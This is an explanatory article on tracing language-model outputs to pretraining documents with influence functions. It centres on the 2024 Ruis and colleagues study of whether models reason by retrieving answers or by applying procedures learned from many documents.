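# Pretraining Data Behind Reasoning and Procedural Knowledge in Language Models

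## Retrieval, procedures and how influence on a model is estimated

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a corpus of web pages, books, forum posts and code that may contain trillions of tokens. Smaller stages then teach it to follow instructions. The finished model can name the tallest mountain in the world, and it can also work through a maths problem, writing intermediate steps (its reasoning trace) before the answer.

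To answer the mountain question, the model has to recall something in its training text. For the maths problem, it may also be recalling, from documents that contained the answer or the results of the steps, or it may be applying a method it learned from many documents to new numbers. This matters to anyone who assembles training data, because a model that relies on recall needs a corpus that covers every case, while fewer documents may be enough for a model that applies methods, if they show the methods clearly. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* by tracing the answers of two commercial models back to pretraining documents, and much of the later work responds to theirs.

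### One slope, two explanations

One of the study's prompts is to find the slope of the line through the points (93, 28) and (74, 47). The slope is the difference in y divided by the difference in x, which gives (47 − 28) / (74 − 93) = 19 / −19 = −1. The smaller of the two models, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), calculated both differences and their ratio correctly. It then wrote that it would multiply the result by −1, which was unnecessary, but it didn't do so, and its final answer of −1 was correct. The mistake could come from misapplying a method or from badly combining two remembered solutions, so it doesn't show which the model was doing.

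Under the retrieval hypothesis, the model produces the answer, or the answers to its steps, because specific training documents stated them. The model need not have seen this exact question. One document might contain 47 − 28 = 19 and another 74 − 93 = −19, and the model would combine the results. A few documents would then account for most of the influence on the completion, and a slope question with other numbers would depend on other documents. In a blog post about the work, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues describe this as a common view among researchers, and the post's narrator recalls thinking it might be right when starting the project. Retrieval would be a poor strategy for a subject as regular as arithmetic, but it is not absurd for sums this small.

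The alternative is procedural generalization. A pretraining corpus contains many documents that show how to find a slope, such as textbook pages, worked forum answers and short programs. Procedural knowledge is the knowledge of how to reach a solution, which these documents convey. If the model relies on this knowledge, each document should contribute a little to the completion. The same documents should also contribute to every slope question, because the method is the same for any pair of points.

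### Why a held-out test cannot decide

Machine learning researchers typically tell memory from generalization by training a model on some questions and testing it on others they held back. This method fails if the test questions or their answers were also in the training data, which is called contamination.

Developers search their training data for benchmark questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, describes a scan of all the training data for runs of eight tokens shared with benchmark questions. The highest contamination rate it reports for any part of the data is 0.026% of documents. It also acknowledges that the scan will miss paraphrased or translated questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search of post-training data that also compares meanings. This search found samples matching 1,808 benchmark questions, 6% of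 those checked, across 22 of 30 benchmarks.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report the largest figures in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data of Olmo 3, whose training data are public, for "semantic duplicates", which are items that differ in wording from a test question but equip the model to solve it. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one, as did 76% of the competition problems in the CodeForces set. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. A language model did most of the judging. When checked against hand-labelled pairs, it missed true duplicates more often than it flagged false ones, so the counts are more likely too low than too high.

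Their definition also makes it hard to say what should count as contamination, because it includes training items that pose a more general problem solvable by the same algorithm. A program that returns the slope through any two points would arguably count as a duplicate of the question about (93, 28) and (74, 47), although it contains neither the numbers nor the answer. Under the procedural hypothesis, a model ought to learn from exactly this kind of document. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half. Recall of particular answers cannot explain the gain on the half whose duplicates were left out. Yet in most of their experiments the gains did not carry over to related benchmarks, so the model had not learned to reason better in general either.

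For elementary arithmetic, training data cannot realistically be kept cleanly separate from test questions. Trillions of tokens almost certainly include a price list or school worksheet containing 47 − 28 = 19, and a filter for benchmark questions would not remove it. Its presence shows only that the model could have retrieved the step. Determining whether it did requires finding out what the completion depended on.

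### Influence as a counterfactual

The direct way to measure a document's influence on a completion is to delete the document, retrain the model and see how the completion's probability changes. This is impractical for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate the result without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into modern machine learning. The method starts from a slight increase or decrease in the document's weight in training, rather than its removal from the corpus.

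Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(x, θ) for the loss on document x, which is large when the model predicts the document's tokens badly. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over N documents. Now add an extra weight ε to the loss of one document x. The best θ shifts, and the influence of x on the parameters is the rate of that shift at ε = 0. At the best θ the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(x, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ). The chain rule carries this over to any quantity f that depends smoothly on the parameters:

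I_f(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here ∇L(x, θ) is the gradient of the document's loss, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and ∇f(θ) is the gradient of f. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change. The formula multiplies one gradient by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. The raised T means that it then multiplies the result and the other gradient entry by entry and adds up the products.

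In work on language models, f is usually the log-probability of a completion given its prompt, and the prompt and completion together are called the query. A positive score then means that more weight on the document would make the completion more likely, and a negative score means less likely. Koh and Liang instead take f to be the loss on a test example, which reverses the signs. The score is for the completion the model wrote, whether or not it is correct, so a high positive score may mean that the document makes a mistake more likely.

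The arithmetic can be done by hand for a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the data 1, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 3. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so H = 1. At θ = 3, the gradient for the point 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. If f is θ, then ∇f = 1 and the influence of the point is −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3, meaning that θ rises at a rate of 3 per unit of extra weight on that point. Removing one of three points changes its weight by −1/3, so the predicted shift in θ is −1, from 3 to 2. Refitting on the remaining points, 1 and 2, actually gives 1.5.

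The gap arises because the estimate is first-order. As the weight on the point 6 varies, the true best value follows the curve θ(ε) = (3 + 6ε)/(1 + ε), while the formula follows the curve's tangent at ε = 0. Equivalently, removing the point lowers the curvature H from 1 to 2/3, but the formula keeps H at 1. For the mean of N numbers, the estimate is always (N − 1)/N of the true shift, which is two thirds with three points and nearly all of it with a million. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining when they removed influential images one at a time from the 55,000 used to train a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Removing many documents at once is a bigger change, and adding up their individual scores can miss how they act together.

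The same toy data show where the signs come from. Suppose the query is the value 5 and f is its log-probability under a bell curve centred on θ with standard deviation 1, which is −½(θ − 5)² plus a constant. At θ = 3 the gradient of f is 2, and the scores are 6 for the data point 6, −4 for the point 1 and −2 for the point 2. The point 6 pulls θ towards the query, and the other two pull it away. Those two points have negative scores even though nothing is wrong with them, and a document with a negative score likewise need not contain an error.

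Strictly, the score I_f is a rate, and adding one copy of a document corresponds to ε = 1/N. That factor is the same for every document, so it doesn't change their ranking. Ruis and colleagues read a score of 1 as an increase of 1 in the completion's log-probability, which multiplies the probability by about 2.7. They then divide each score by the completion's information content, −log p, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), to compare queries of different lengths.

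### EK-FAC and gradient similarity

The derivation assumed a single best θ and training that reaches it. Neither assumption holds for large networks, because many parameter settings fit the data equally well and developers stop training before the loss settles. H may then have no inverse, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, which leaves the formula undefined. The usual remedy replaces H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian with no negative curvature, and λ is a small positive number added to each diagonal entry. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the new formula describes a local adjustment, in which the document gains or loses weight while a penalty keeps the parameters and outputs close to those of the trained model. The score therefore estimates changes near the finished model rather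 than the effect of retraining from the beginning, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, expect it to miss large reorganizations that happen during training.

The other obstacle is the size of the matrix, which would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues made the calculation feasible for models of up to 52 billion parameters with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats the layers of the network as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. It builds each block from two much smaller matrices, one summarizing the signals that enter the layer and the other summarizing the gradients at its output, as though the two were unrelated. It then keeps the principal directions that follow from this assumption and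 remeasures how much the gradients vary along each one. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed, as did Ruis and colleagues. The independence assumptions make the estimates somewhat less accurate, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports better estimates from a method that starts from EK-FAC and refines its result iteratively.

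Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature and compares ∇f and ∇L(x, θ) directly, by multiplying their corresponding entries and summing the products, often after scaling both gradients to the same length. In the toy example H = 1, so the two methods agree. They differ when the loss is steep in some directions and flat in others. A change along a steep direction would worsen the model's predictions on the rest of the corpus, so H⁻¹ gives it less weight; Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. When they dropped H⁻¹ from their calculation for a test image of a 7, every training image of a 7 appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

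Ruis and colleagues tested how much the correction helps by retraining. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that involves some counting and subtraction, then removed 2,000 of the examples and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on 50 validation questions was 57% after random removal, 43% after removing the examples ranked highest by gradient similarity, and 38% after removing those ranked highest by EK-FAC. When only 1,000 examples were removed, the two rankings did equally well. The test supports EK-FAC by a modest margin, but it covers only fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Nobody has checked the scores by rerunning pretraining at full scale.

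### Documents that contribute and documents that match

Searching training data for the words of an output is a less compute-intensive way to connect the two. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this within seconds across an open model's 4.6 trillion training tokens. In one example, the model solves a competition problem in combinatorics, and a step of its working, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in the post-training data. Liu and colleagues warn against reading such matches as causes of the output. The model could have retrieved this line, but a model that had learned the method would write the same one, because the formula has one standard notation and one result.

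Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of source for a model's output in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative source supports what the output says, whether or not the model was trained on it. A contributive source is a training document that made the model more likely to produce the output. They suggest that a case for memorization needs a source that is both an exact match for the output and highly influential.

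Even for plain facts, the text that states the answer is not always the text that most influences the model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of about 5,400 facts, using both BM25, a standard keyword search, and an influence method of their own. Keyword search was much better at finding sentences that state the fact, with at least one in its first ten results for 77% of the facts, compared with 50% for the influence method. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model for one further step on each retrieved sentence and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The influential sentences raised it by an average of 0.90 percentage points, compared with 0.41 for the keyword matches and 0.52 for sentences known to state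 the fact. Some of the influential text worked through association. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage ranked most influential was about a different man named Alemayehu, a professor in California.

A low score for a matching document is harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues suspect that models learn very common facts early, so the documents that state them produce almost no gradient at the final checkpoint. Repetition can also lower scores. If ten thousand documents contain 47 − 28 = 19, slightly reweighting any one of them changes almost nothing, even if the model learned the answer from them collectively. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats reweighting one document, removing it and replacing part of the corpus as separate counterfactuals. An estimate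 of the effect of reweighting does not establish the effect of removal or replacement.

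## The 2024 study: how one document's influence carries across questions

Ruis and colleagues tested whether questions with different numbers depend on the same documents. They scored one large sample of pretraining documents against many questions and compared the scores across questions. They used two models from Cohere, the 7-billion-parameter and 35-billion-parameter versions of Command R (7B and 35B). Cohere trained both on the same data, so differences between them cannot come from the corpus.

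### Documents, queries and models

Ranking an entire pretraining corpus for even one query would take about as much computing as pretraining itself, so the researchers used a sample. They went through the training data in the order the models saw it and randomly drew six examples from each batch, the group of documents a model processes in one training step. This gave them 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. The documents are spread evenly over the course of training and have roughly the same mix of sources as the full corpus. The researchers chose 512 tokens because longer passages tend to cover several topics, which makes it hard to see why a document matters.

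The researchers could make only one pass through the sample, so they had to hold the gradients of all the queries in memory at once. Each gradient is as large as all the model's feed-forward layers together, so they compressed the gradients and limited themselves to 100 queries per model. This produced 200 rankings and a billion scores across the two models. They estimated the EK-FAC curvature from 100,000 documents. To check how much their shortcuts affected the scores, they compared the results with a fuller calculation on a model of 124 million parameters. The correlation was 0.95 with the settings they used for the 7B model and 0.93 with those for the 35B.

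For each model, 40 of the queries are factual. The model answers half of them correctly and half incorrectly, which let the researchers also study failures of recall. The 35B model needed harder questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened, so the two models' lists of factual queries share only 16 prompts.

Another 40 queries require reasoning, 20 from each of two tasks. The researchers tried the models on 100 questions of each type and kept the tasks on which a model got at least 80% right when the prompt told it to think step by step. To reach that bar they had to make the questions easier, as Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) explain in their blog post about the study. No question has a fraction as its answer, and each task has its own limits:

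- Two-step arithmetic, for the 7B model only, uses numbers from 0 to 20 and always has a positive answer. An example is (7 − 4) × 7.
- Slope questions, with the same 20 prompts for both models, use coordinates from 0 to 100 and may have negative answers.
- Linear equations, for the 35B model only, use numbers from 0 to 100. The unknown is always x and always positive, as in 5x + 21 = 91.

The last 20 are control queries, which look like factual or reasoning queries but have their answers in the prompt. One describes the planet Zog, whose tallest mountain is the 29,029-foot Wirtu, and asks for the name and height of its largest mountain. Another gives the slope of a line as −22, asks for the slope, and tells the model to think step by step. If two control queries have similar scores, the cause must be something other than shared reasoning, perhaps their topic or wording.

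Cohere's base models, which have had only pretraining, follow instructions poorly, so the researchers generated the completions and computed the query gradients with versions that Cohere had fine-tuned on demonstrations. The document gradients and the curvature come from the base models. Combining these with the query gradients requires assuming that fine-tuning's own curvature matrix is the identity, which leaves a gradient unchanged. The design also ignores the fine-tuning data. Ruis and colleagues defend this by citing earlier findings that fine-tuning mainly enhances abilities a model already has. That may well be true of subtraction, but the demonstrations are a likely source of the completions' layout, with its numbered steps and concluding sentences, and layout affects the scores.

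### Influence per nat

Dividing by nats matters here because a slope completion can run to a dozen lines, while the answer about Mount Everest takes a sentence or two. A completion's information content is the sum over its tokens, where a token to which the model gave probability p contributes −ln p nats. An almost certain token contributes close to zero, and a token with a probability of 1/e, or about 37%, contributes one.

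Suppose a factual answer carries 5 nats of information and a slope calculation carries 20. If one document raises the log-probability of each by 0.1, its score per nat is 0.02 for the fact and 0.005 for the slope. Even a raw score of 0.1 is high, since Grosse and colleagues rarely found larger ones in a 52-billion-parameter model. For the eight queries whose scores they plotted, no document reached 1. They concluded that the model had learned the completions from many documents combined, because each completion carried far more than one nat.

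Dividing all of a query's scores by the same number changes neither their order nor their correlation with any other query's scores. The choice of unit therefore doesn't affect the study's correlations, but it matters a good deal when the researchers compare how large the influence is for facts and for reasoning.

### Correlations between queries

For every pair of queries, Ruis and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of 5 million scores, which is 1 when the scores rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The average correlation among the 7B model's slope queries is 0.32. The average between those queries and the control query about the slope of −22 is only 0.05, although the control completion also discusses lines, slopes and changes in y. Scores for different factual queries are almost uncorrelated, with averages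 of 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B.

The researchers also report that the correlations within reasoning tasks are highly significant, but with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.003 would pass any ordinary significance test, so the size of the correlations is more informative. At a correlation of 0.32, a document's score on one slope query accounts for about 10% of the variation in scores on another. This is well above the controls, but the phrase "strongly predictive" in the researchers' summary fits only some of the pairs.

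The correlations vary widely around their average. To describe this spread, the researchers found the highest correlation between any query in a group and any query outside it, then counted the pairs within the group that exceeded this threshold. For the 35B model's slope queries, the threshold is 0.30. A group of 20 queries has 190 pairs, and a group of 40 has 780.

| Query group | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation | Highest correlation in the group |
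|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 (73%) | 0.96 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 (63%) | 0.88 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 (44%) | 0.96 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 (18%) | 0.95 |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 (0.6%) | 0.63 |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 | – |

The bar is strict because a single unusual pair can raise it, yet most slope pairs exceed it. However, the 190 pairs come from only 20 queries, so they are not independent tests. One query with an oddly worded completion can lower the values for all 19 pairs that include it.

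For slopes and arithmetic, the researchers found that many documents help, or hurt, a whole family of questions at once. These figures are hard to reconcile with a model that assembles its completions from remembered results. In such a model, a document that states 47 − 28 = 19 should help only with the few questions that contain that subtraction.

Linear equations are the exception. Their average correlation is 0.16, compared with 0.10 among the 35B model's reasoning controls, which share no procedure. Ruis and colleagues concede that features more superficial than procedural knowledge can mostly explain the correlations for this task. They connect this with the model's weaker ability on the task, since it met the 80% threshold only when x was positive. The procedural finding therefore holds for three of the four combinations of model and task. The linear equation results don't support retrieval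 either, because the researchers never found the answers among the most influential documents. The scores therefore give little indication of how the model solves most of these equations.

The study also found no sign that influence carries over from one kind of reasoning to another. This is a little surprising, because slope questions and linear equations are both solved by a subtraction followed by a division. Documents that taught these operations in general ought to contribute to both. The scores must therefore reflect something narrower, such as the slope formula and the text that usually surrounds it.

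### Same method, different layout

One pair of slope queries for the 35B model helps to explain what the scores depend on. One query concerns the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19), which has slope −43, and the other concerns the line through (90, 20) and (94, 64), which has slope 11. The calculations have no subtraction or division in common, but the completions are otherwise identical. Each gives the formula, restates the points, substitutes them, subtracts and divides. The correlation between the two queries' scores is 0.89.

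In another pair, one question is about the line through (62, 31) and (61, 53), and the other is about the line through (79, 47) and (80, 25). This time both calculations arrive at −22 divided by 1, so both answers are −22. The completions also use the same formula in almost the same words, but one has fewer line breaks. The correlation is 0.55.

The pair that shares a division and an answer has the lower correlation, which counts against retrieval, because it should have the higher one if stored results drove the scores. But a difference in procedure can't explain the drop from 0.89 to 0.55, since all four completions follow the same procedure. Ruis and colleagues attribute the drop to the layout.

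The arithmetic queries show a similar pattern. The scores for (5 − 3) × 12 and (4 − 2) × 15 have a correlation of 0.94, and the completions use the same sentences with different numbers. The correlation is 0.49 for (5 + 6) × 10 and (6 + 10) × 6, where the model phrased its second step differently. All four problems have one operation inside the brackets and a multiplication outside them.

Similar wording can also produce a correlation when the model has nothing to work out. In one pair of control queries, one prompt states that there are 21 kids in a bus, the other states that there are 132 marbles in a jar, and each asks how many there are. Their correlation is 0.38, higher than the average for slopes. The highest correlation between two factual queries, 0.63, is between a question about the chemical symbol for gold and one about the name for a housefly's larva. The questions share no facts,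 but both begin with "what", and the model answered both in a short sentence with the answer in quotation marks.

Wording does not fully explain the correlations between questions. The 35B model answered one control question with a short explanation of what a slope is and another with a single sentence about two bananas on a tree, yet the documents' influence scores for the two still have a correlation of 0.35. The correlation is stronger among documents with negative scores (0.44) than among those with positive scores (about 0.2). The researchers suggest that some documents may be unhelpful for this general type of completion, whatever the question.

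They conclude that both procedure and formatting drive the correlations, and that the highest values occur where the two coincide. The controls partly support this, because a shared topic and an instruction to think step by step do not by themselves produce correlations like those among the slope queries. But the controls lack both reasoning and the lines of formula and substitution that make up most of a slope completion. Separating the two explanations properly would require completions with the same layout but a different method, and the control set contains none.

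The score makes the problem worse because it adds up the contributions of all the tokens in a completion, and tokens the model already predicted with high confidence have small gradients. A model that solves most slope questions may predict 43 as the result of 62 − 19 with more confidence than it predicts that the answer will open with a formula rather than a numbered list. If so, the score will reflect the choice of wording much more than the arithmetic.

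The particular numbers in a question hardly seem to affect the correlations, and Ruis and colleagues also suggest that the attention layers may determine this part of the completion. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, for example from the points in the prompt to the line where the model subtracts them. The study holds these layers fixed, so it would miss anything the models learned there about handling numbers.

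### How much each document matters

To compare the size of the influence, the researchers also ranked the documents with positive scores for each query and added up the scores per nat from the top down. At any depth in the ranking, the total is higher for most factual queries than for reasoning queries. The total also varies more among factual queries, and a few of them fall below the reasoning queries. Both differences are larger for the 35B model. Documents with negative scores show much the same pattern.

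Ruis and colleagues take the lower totals to mean that the models rely less on each individual document when they reason. They attribute the variability to sampling. If only a few documents in the corpus state a fact, chance determines whether the sample includes them, so the total will be high for some facts and low for others. Documents that show how to subtract or find a slope are common enough that any large sample will contain plenty, so the total should be steady.

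The control queries cast doubt on this interpretation. Their totals are also higher and more variable than those of the reasoning queries. The researchers take this as evidence that low, steady influence is specific to reasoning. But the control question about the planet Zog doesn't require recalling any facts from pretraining. If high, variable influence were a sign of fact retrieval, the control queries should not have it.

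Length may be a simpler explanation. A score per nat is in effect an average over a completion's tokens, weighted by the information each carries. Averages over many tokens are less extreme and vary less than averages over a few. Reasoning traces are long, while factual answers and many of the control completions are a sentence or two, so reasoning scores should be lower and steadier even if the models relied on documents in the same way for all of them. Comparing completions of equal length would show how much of the difference remains.

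Comparing the two models on the same prompts avoids some of these difficulties. The blog post by Ruis and colleagues gives the ratio of the 35B model's scores to the 7B model's for the 50,000 most positively influential documents. The average ratio is 1.9 for factual queries and 1.3 for reasoning queries. The researchers infer that the larger model learns more from the same documents, especially about facts. For the 50,000 most negatively influential documents, the ratio is 0.85 for factual queries and 1.53 for reasoning queries, so the larger model's higher positive scores for facts don't reflect a general increase in score size.

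### Concentration at the top of the ranking

For the 35B model, the researchers found that influence was more concentrated for reasoning than for facts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if retrieval depended on a few documents.

The researchers measured how concentrated influence was by fitting a power law to the scores of the 500 highest-ranked documents for each query. In a power law, the score at rank r is proportional to r raised to a fixed exponent, and a more negative exponent means that scores fall faster with rank. For the 35B model, the average exponent was −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts on questions it answered correctly, and −0.38 for reasoning and −0.34 for facts on questions it got wrong. For the 7B model, the difference on correct answers was smaller (−0.36 for reasoning and −0.34 for facts), and it disappeared when wrong answers were included.

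These differences are slight. On the fitted curves, the top document has about 9.4 times the score of the 500th for reasoning (exponent −0.36) and about 7.3 times for facts (exponent −0.32). The top ten documents account for roughly 7% of the top 500's combined influence for reasoning and 6% for facts. Even when the 35B model recalls a fact, the influence on its answer is spread over many documents.

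Ruis and colleagues' explanation is that a model may have to see a fact many times before memorizing it, which would divide the influence among all the documents that repeat it. In support, they point out that the answer to a factual question often appears in several of its most influential documents. They add that web pages and news dominate the pretraining data, and that these are more likely to contain something relevant to a factual question than to a question about slopes, even far down the ranking.

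They also warn that the result may be noise. The reasoning query with the steepest curve asks for the slope of the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92), and its most influential document is a web page about a lunar eclipse seen from the Phoenix Islands in December 1946. No other query has an unrelated document in first place, but seemingly irrelevant documents appeared more often in the 35B model's rankings than in the 7B's. In big models, influence functions are known to favour documents with very large gradients, whatever their subject. Grosse and colleagues saw similar oddities and could not tell whether these were errors or real influence.

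The researchers doubt that noise can explain the difference between factual and slope questions, because it should affect both equally. But noise could affect slope questions more, because genuine scores per nat are lower for reasoning. A spurious score of a given size would then stand out more at the top of a reasoning ranking and make the curve steeper.

A second measure, the share of positive influence held by the top few percent of documents, also rises faster for reasoning in the 35B model. Grosse and colleagues used the same measure on a 22-billion-parameter model and found that the top 1% of documents held between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. They call the measure very crude. Many small positive scores may be random and cancel against small negative ones, but the measure counts only the positive ones, so it inflates the total and understates the top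 documents' share.

### Rare documents and common sums

The sample may also have missed the documents that matter most. If the corpus held a trillion tokens, for example, any given document would have had a 1 in 400 chance of being included in the 2.5 billion tokens sampled. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite conclusion is therefore possible. The models might depend on reasoning documents so rare that the sample contains none of them, and the low scores would then come only from documents that hardly matter.

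They consider this unlikely because the top documents for reasoning queries are plainly relevant, and because the sample contains answers to many of the reasoning steps, but with low scores. They also cite the correlations within tasks, which are absent among most of the controls. The correlations are weaker evidence on this point, since they reflect only the sampled documents and would look the same if a rare document supplied the numbers. A more persuasive argument is that small subtractions and multiplications are among the most common calculations in any corpus, so a model would hardly need rare documents to learn them.

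That argument has a different problem, because repetition lowers the score of each copy. If a model memorized 7 − 4 = 3 from many thousands of documents, each would have a low score, and every large sample would contain about the same number of them. We would therefore expect low, steady influence whether the model learned a method or memorized a sum from many documents. The correlations distinguish the two better, because thousands of copies of 7 − 4 = 3 would not make a document equally useful for finding a slope of −43 and a slope of 11.

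## The 2024 study: what the most influential documents contain

The correlations across queries suggest that many documents help with a family of questions, but they don't show what those documents contain, so Ruis and colleagues read the highest-ranked ones. If the 7B model retrieved the steps for (7 − 4) × 7, documents that state 7 − 4 = 3 or 3 × 7 = 21 should rank high for that query. If it applied a method, the top documents should show how to work through such expressions, whatever numbers they use.

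### How the researchers searched

The researchers first divided each document's score by the size of its gradient and re-ranked the documents, to keep those with very large gradients from filling the top places.

They then searched the top 100 documents for each query with a list of keywords and read every document that contained at least one. They wrote the lists for factual queries by hand. For a question about the world's smallest mammal, the bumblebee bat, the list includes "bat", "bee" and "small". A program generated the lists for reasoning queries. For 5x + 21 = 91, the list includes "91 minus 21 equals 70" and "70/5", but also bare numbers such as 5 and 14, which produced many false positives.

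Ruis and colleagues asked Command R+, a more capable Cohere model with about 100 billion parameters, whether each of the top 500 documents contained the answer, and checked by hand the answers it found. A document counted as answering 4 + 2 if it gave 2 + 4 = 6, put the sum into words or a story, or included it in a longer calculation, but the rearranged version 6 − 2 = 4 did not count. They report that Command R+ found every answer they had found with keywords, as well as others.

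The full answer to a factual query had to appear in a single document. For a reasoning query, the answers to the steps could appear in different documents, but none could be missing.

### Answers to facts and answers to sums

The researchers found the answer in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual queries with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B. They found full answers to two of the 7B model's reasoning queries, both arithmetic, and to none of the 35B's. The paper gives the two as 7.4%, which matches 2 of 27 rather than 2 of all 40 reasoning queries. In their blog post, Ruis and colleagues give the percentages as shares of the queries each model answered correctly, so the factual figures correspond to 11 and 6 of the 20 facts that each model got right.

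For each model, the researchers found the correct answer in the top documents for only one of the 20 facts it got wrong. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores for those queries measure what made the wrong completion more likely, and documents with the correct answer would not be expected to do that.

When the answer to a factual query appears, it is often in several documents. The answer to the Everest question is in the documents at ranks 1, 4, 6 and 7. The answer to a question about who drew 32 canvases of Campbell's soup cans is at ranks 3, 13, 27, 31 and 63. Altogether, the researchers counted 30 appearances for the 7B model and 15 for the 35B, and they attribute the 35B's lower figure to its more obscure questions. Some appearances were in other languages, including one in a Portuguese news item about a 19-year-old American who had climbed Everest.

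The contrast between facts and reasoning is large, but the different standards exaggerate it. If the answer to each step were as easy to find as a fact (a 55% chance for the 7B model) and the steps were independent, both answers to a two-step arithmetic query would turn up about 30% of the time (0.55²), or for six of the 20 queries. All three answers to a slope query, which takes two subtractions and a division, would turn up about 17% of the time, or for three of the 20. The researchers found all the answers for two arithmetic queries and no slope queries. These results still fall short, but by less than a comparison with 55% suggests, and the gap would shrink further if we counted only correct completions.

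For the 35B model, the same calculation starts from 30% and predicts full answers for about two of the 20 linear equations and perhaps one slope query. The chance of finding none would be about 9%, so the fact that none were found is weak evidence against retrieval.

The factual results also show how much the search can miss. A model that correctly names the year a library opened must have learned it somewhere, yet the researchers didn't find the answer in the top 500 documents for 9 of the 20 facts the 7B model got right, or for 14 of those the 35B model got right. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as a sign that influence scores are unreliable at recovering the documents that support a fact. It also objects that the 2024 study never verified that its high-scoring documents have the property that matters to the completion. Because the answer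 is often missing from the top documents even when the model must have recalled it, its absence for a reasoning query doesn't rule out recall.

### A worksheet, a trivia page and a pest-control advert

One of the two reasoning queries whose full answer appears in the documents is (5 − 3) × 12. The document at rank 68 contains the step 2 × 12 = 24. The other step, 5 − 3 = 2, comes from the document at rank 2, a worksheet on the order of operations. Its fourth exercise simplifies 8(6 − 2) ÷ 2(5 − 3) to 8(4) ÷ 2(2) and gets 32. The worksheet never writes 5 − 3 = 2 separately, so a reader has to know the notation to extract it.

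The same worksheet is in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic queries. Ruis and colleagues conclude that it ranks high mainly for reasons other than the answer it contains. Throughout, it uses the method these queries need, evaluating the brackets first and then carrying out the remaining operations. It also labels each operation on its own line and ends with the answer, much as the model's completions do, so its layout may also contribute to its ranking.

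The top document for the Everest question is a list of trivia questions, including one about the highest mountain that gives its height as 29,029 feet. This page is in the top ten for 4 of the 40 factual queries. It answers at least one of the others, about the largest ocean. A pest-control company's page explaining that housefly larvae are called maggots ranks sixth for the 35B model on the question about them and is not in the top ten for any other query.

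These three documents fit the procedural hypothesis well, since the worksheet helps with many questions and the maggot page with only one. But the researchers chose them as illustrations. The trivia page also shows that a document can rank in the top ten for several factual queries when it has the right format, in this case short questions and answers.

### Documents that show how to find a slope

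For the slope queries, the researchers looked for documents that present the procedure itself. With the 7B model, they found at least one in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 queries, and with the 35B for all 20. One of these documents is a JavaScript function that takes the coordinates of two points. If the x-coordinates are equal, it returns the equation of a vertical line. Otherwise it calculates

m = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

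and uses m to return the equation of the line through the points. Another is a multiple-choice question about a line through P(x₁, y₁) and Q(x₂, y₂), whose correct option is the same formula. Neither contains a worked example with numbers, so neither could have supplied the model with the result of a subtraction.

The researchers identified 20 such documents in all, 7 with code and 13 with equations. Eighteen appear in the 7B's top 100 lists and eight in the 35B's, with six in both. The 18 appear 38 times in the 7B's lists, or for about two queries each, while the eight appear 51 times in the 35B's, or for about six each. The greater repetition in the 35B's lists matches the stronger correlations among its slope queries.

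The overlap of six is notable because the two models' scores otherwise barely correlate. For the 36 prompts that both models answered, the average correlation was 0.02, and for slope queries alone it was 0.03. Even when both gave the same answer about the capital of Belgium, the correlation was only 0.19. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model relies on very different data from the smaller one. Much of each ranking could also be noise, in which case the slope documents are among the few with a real signal in both.

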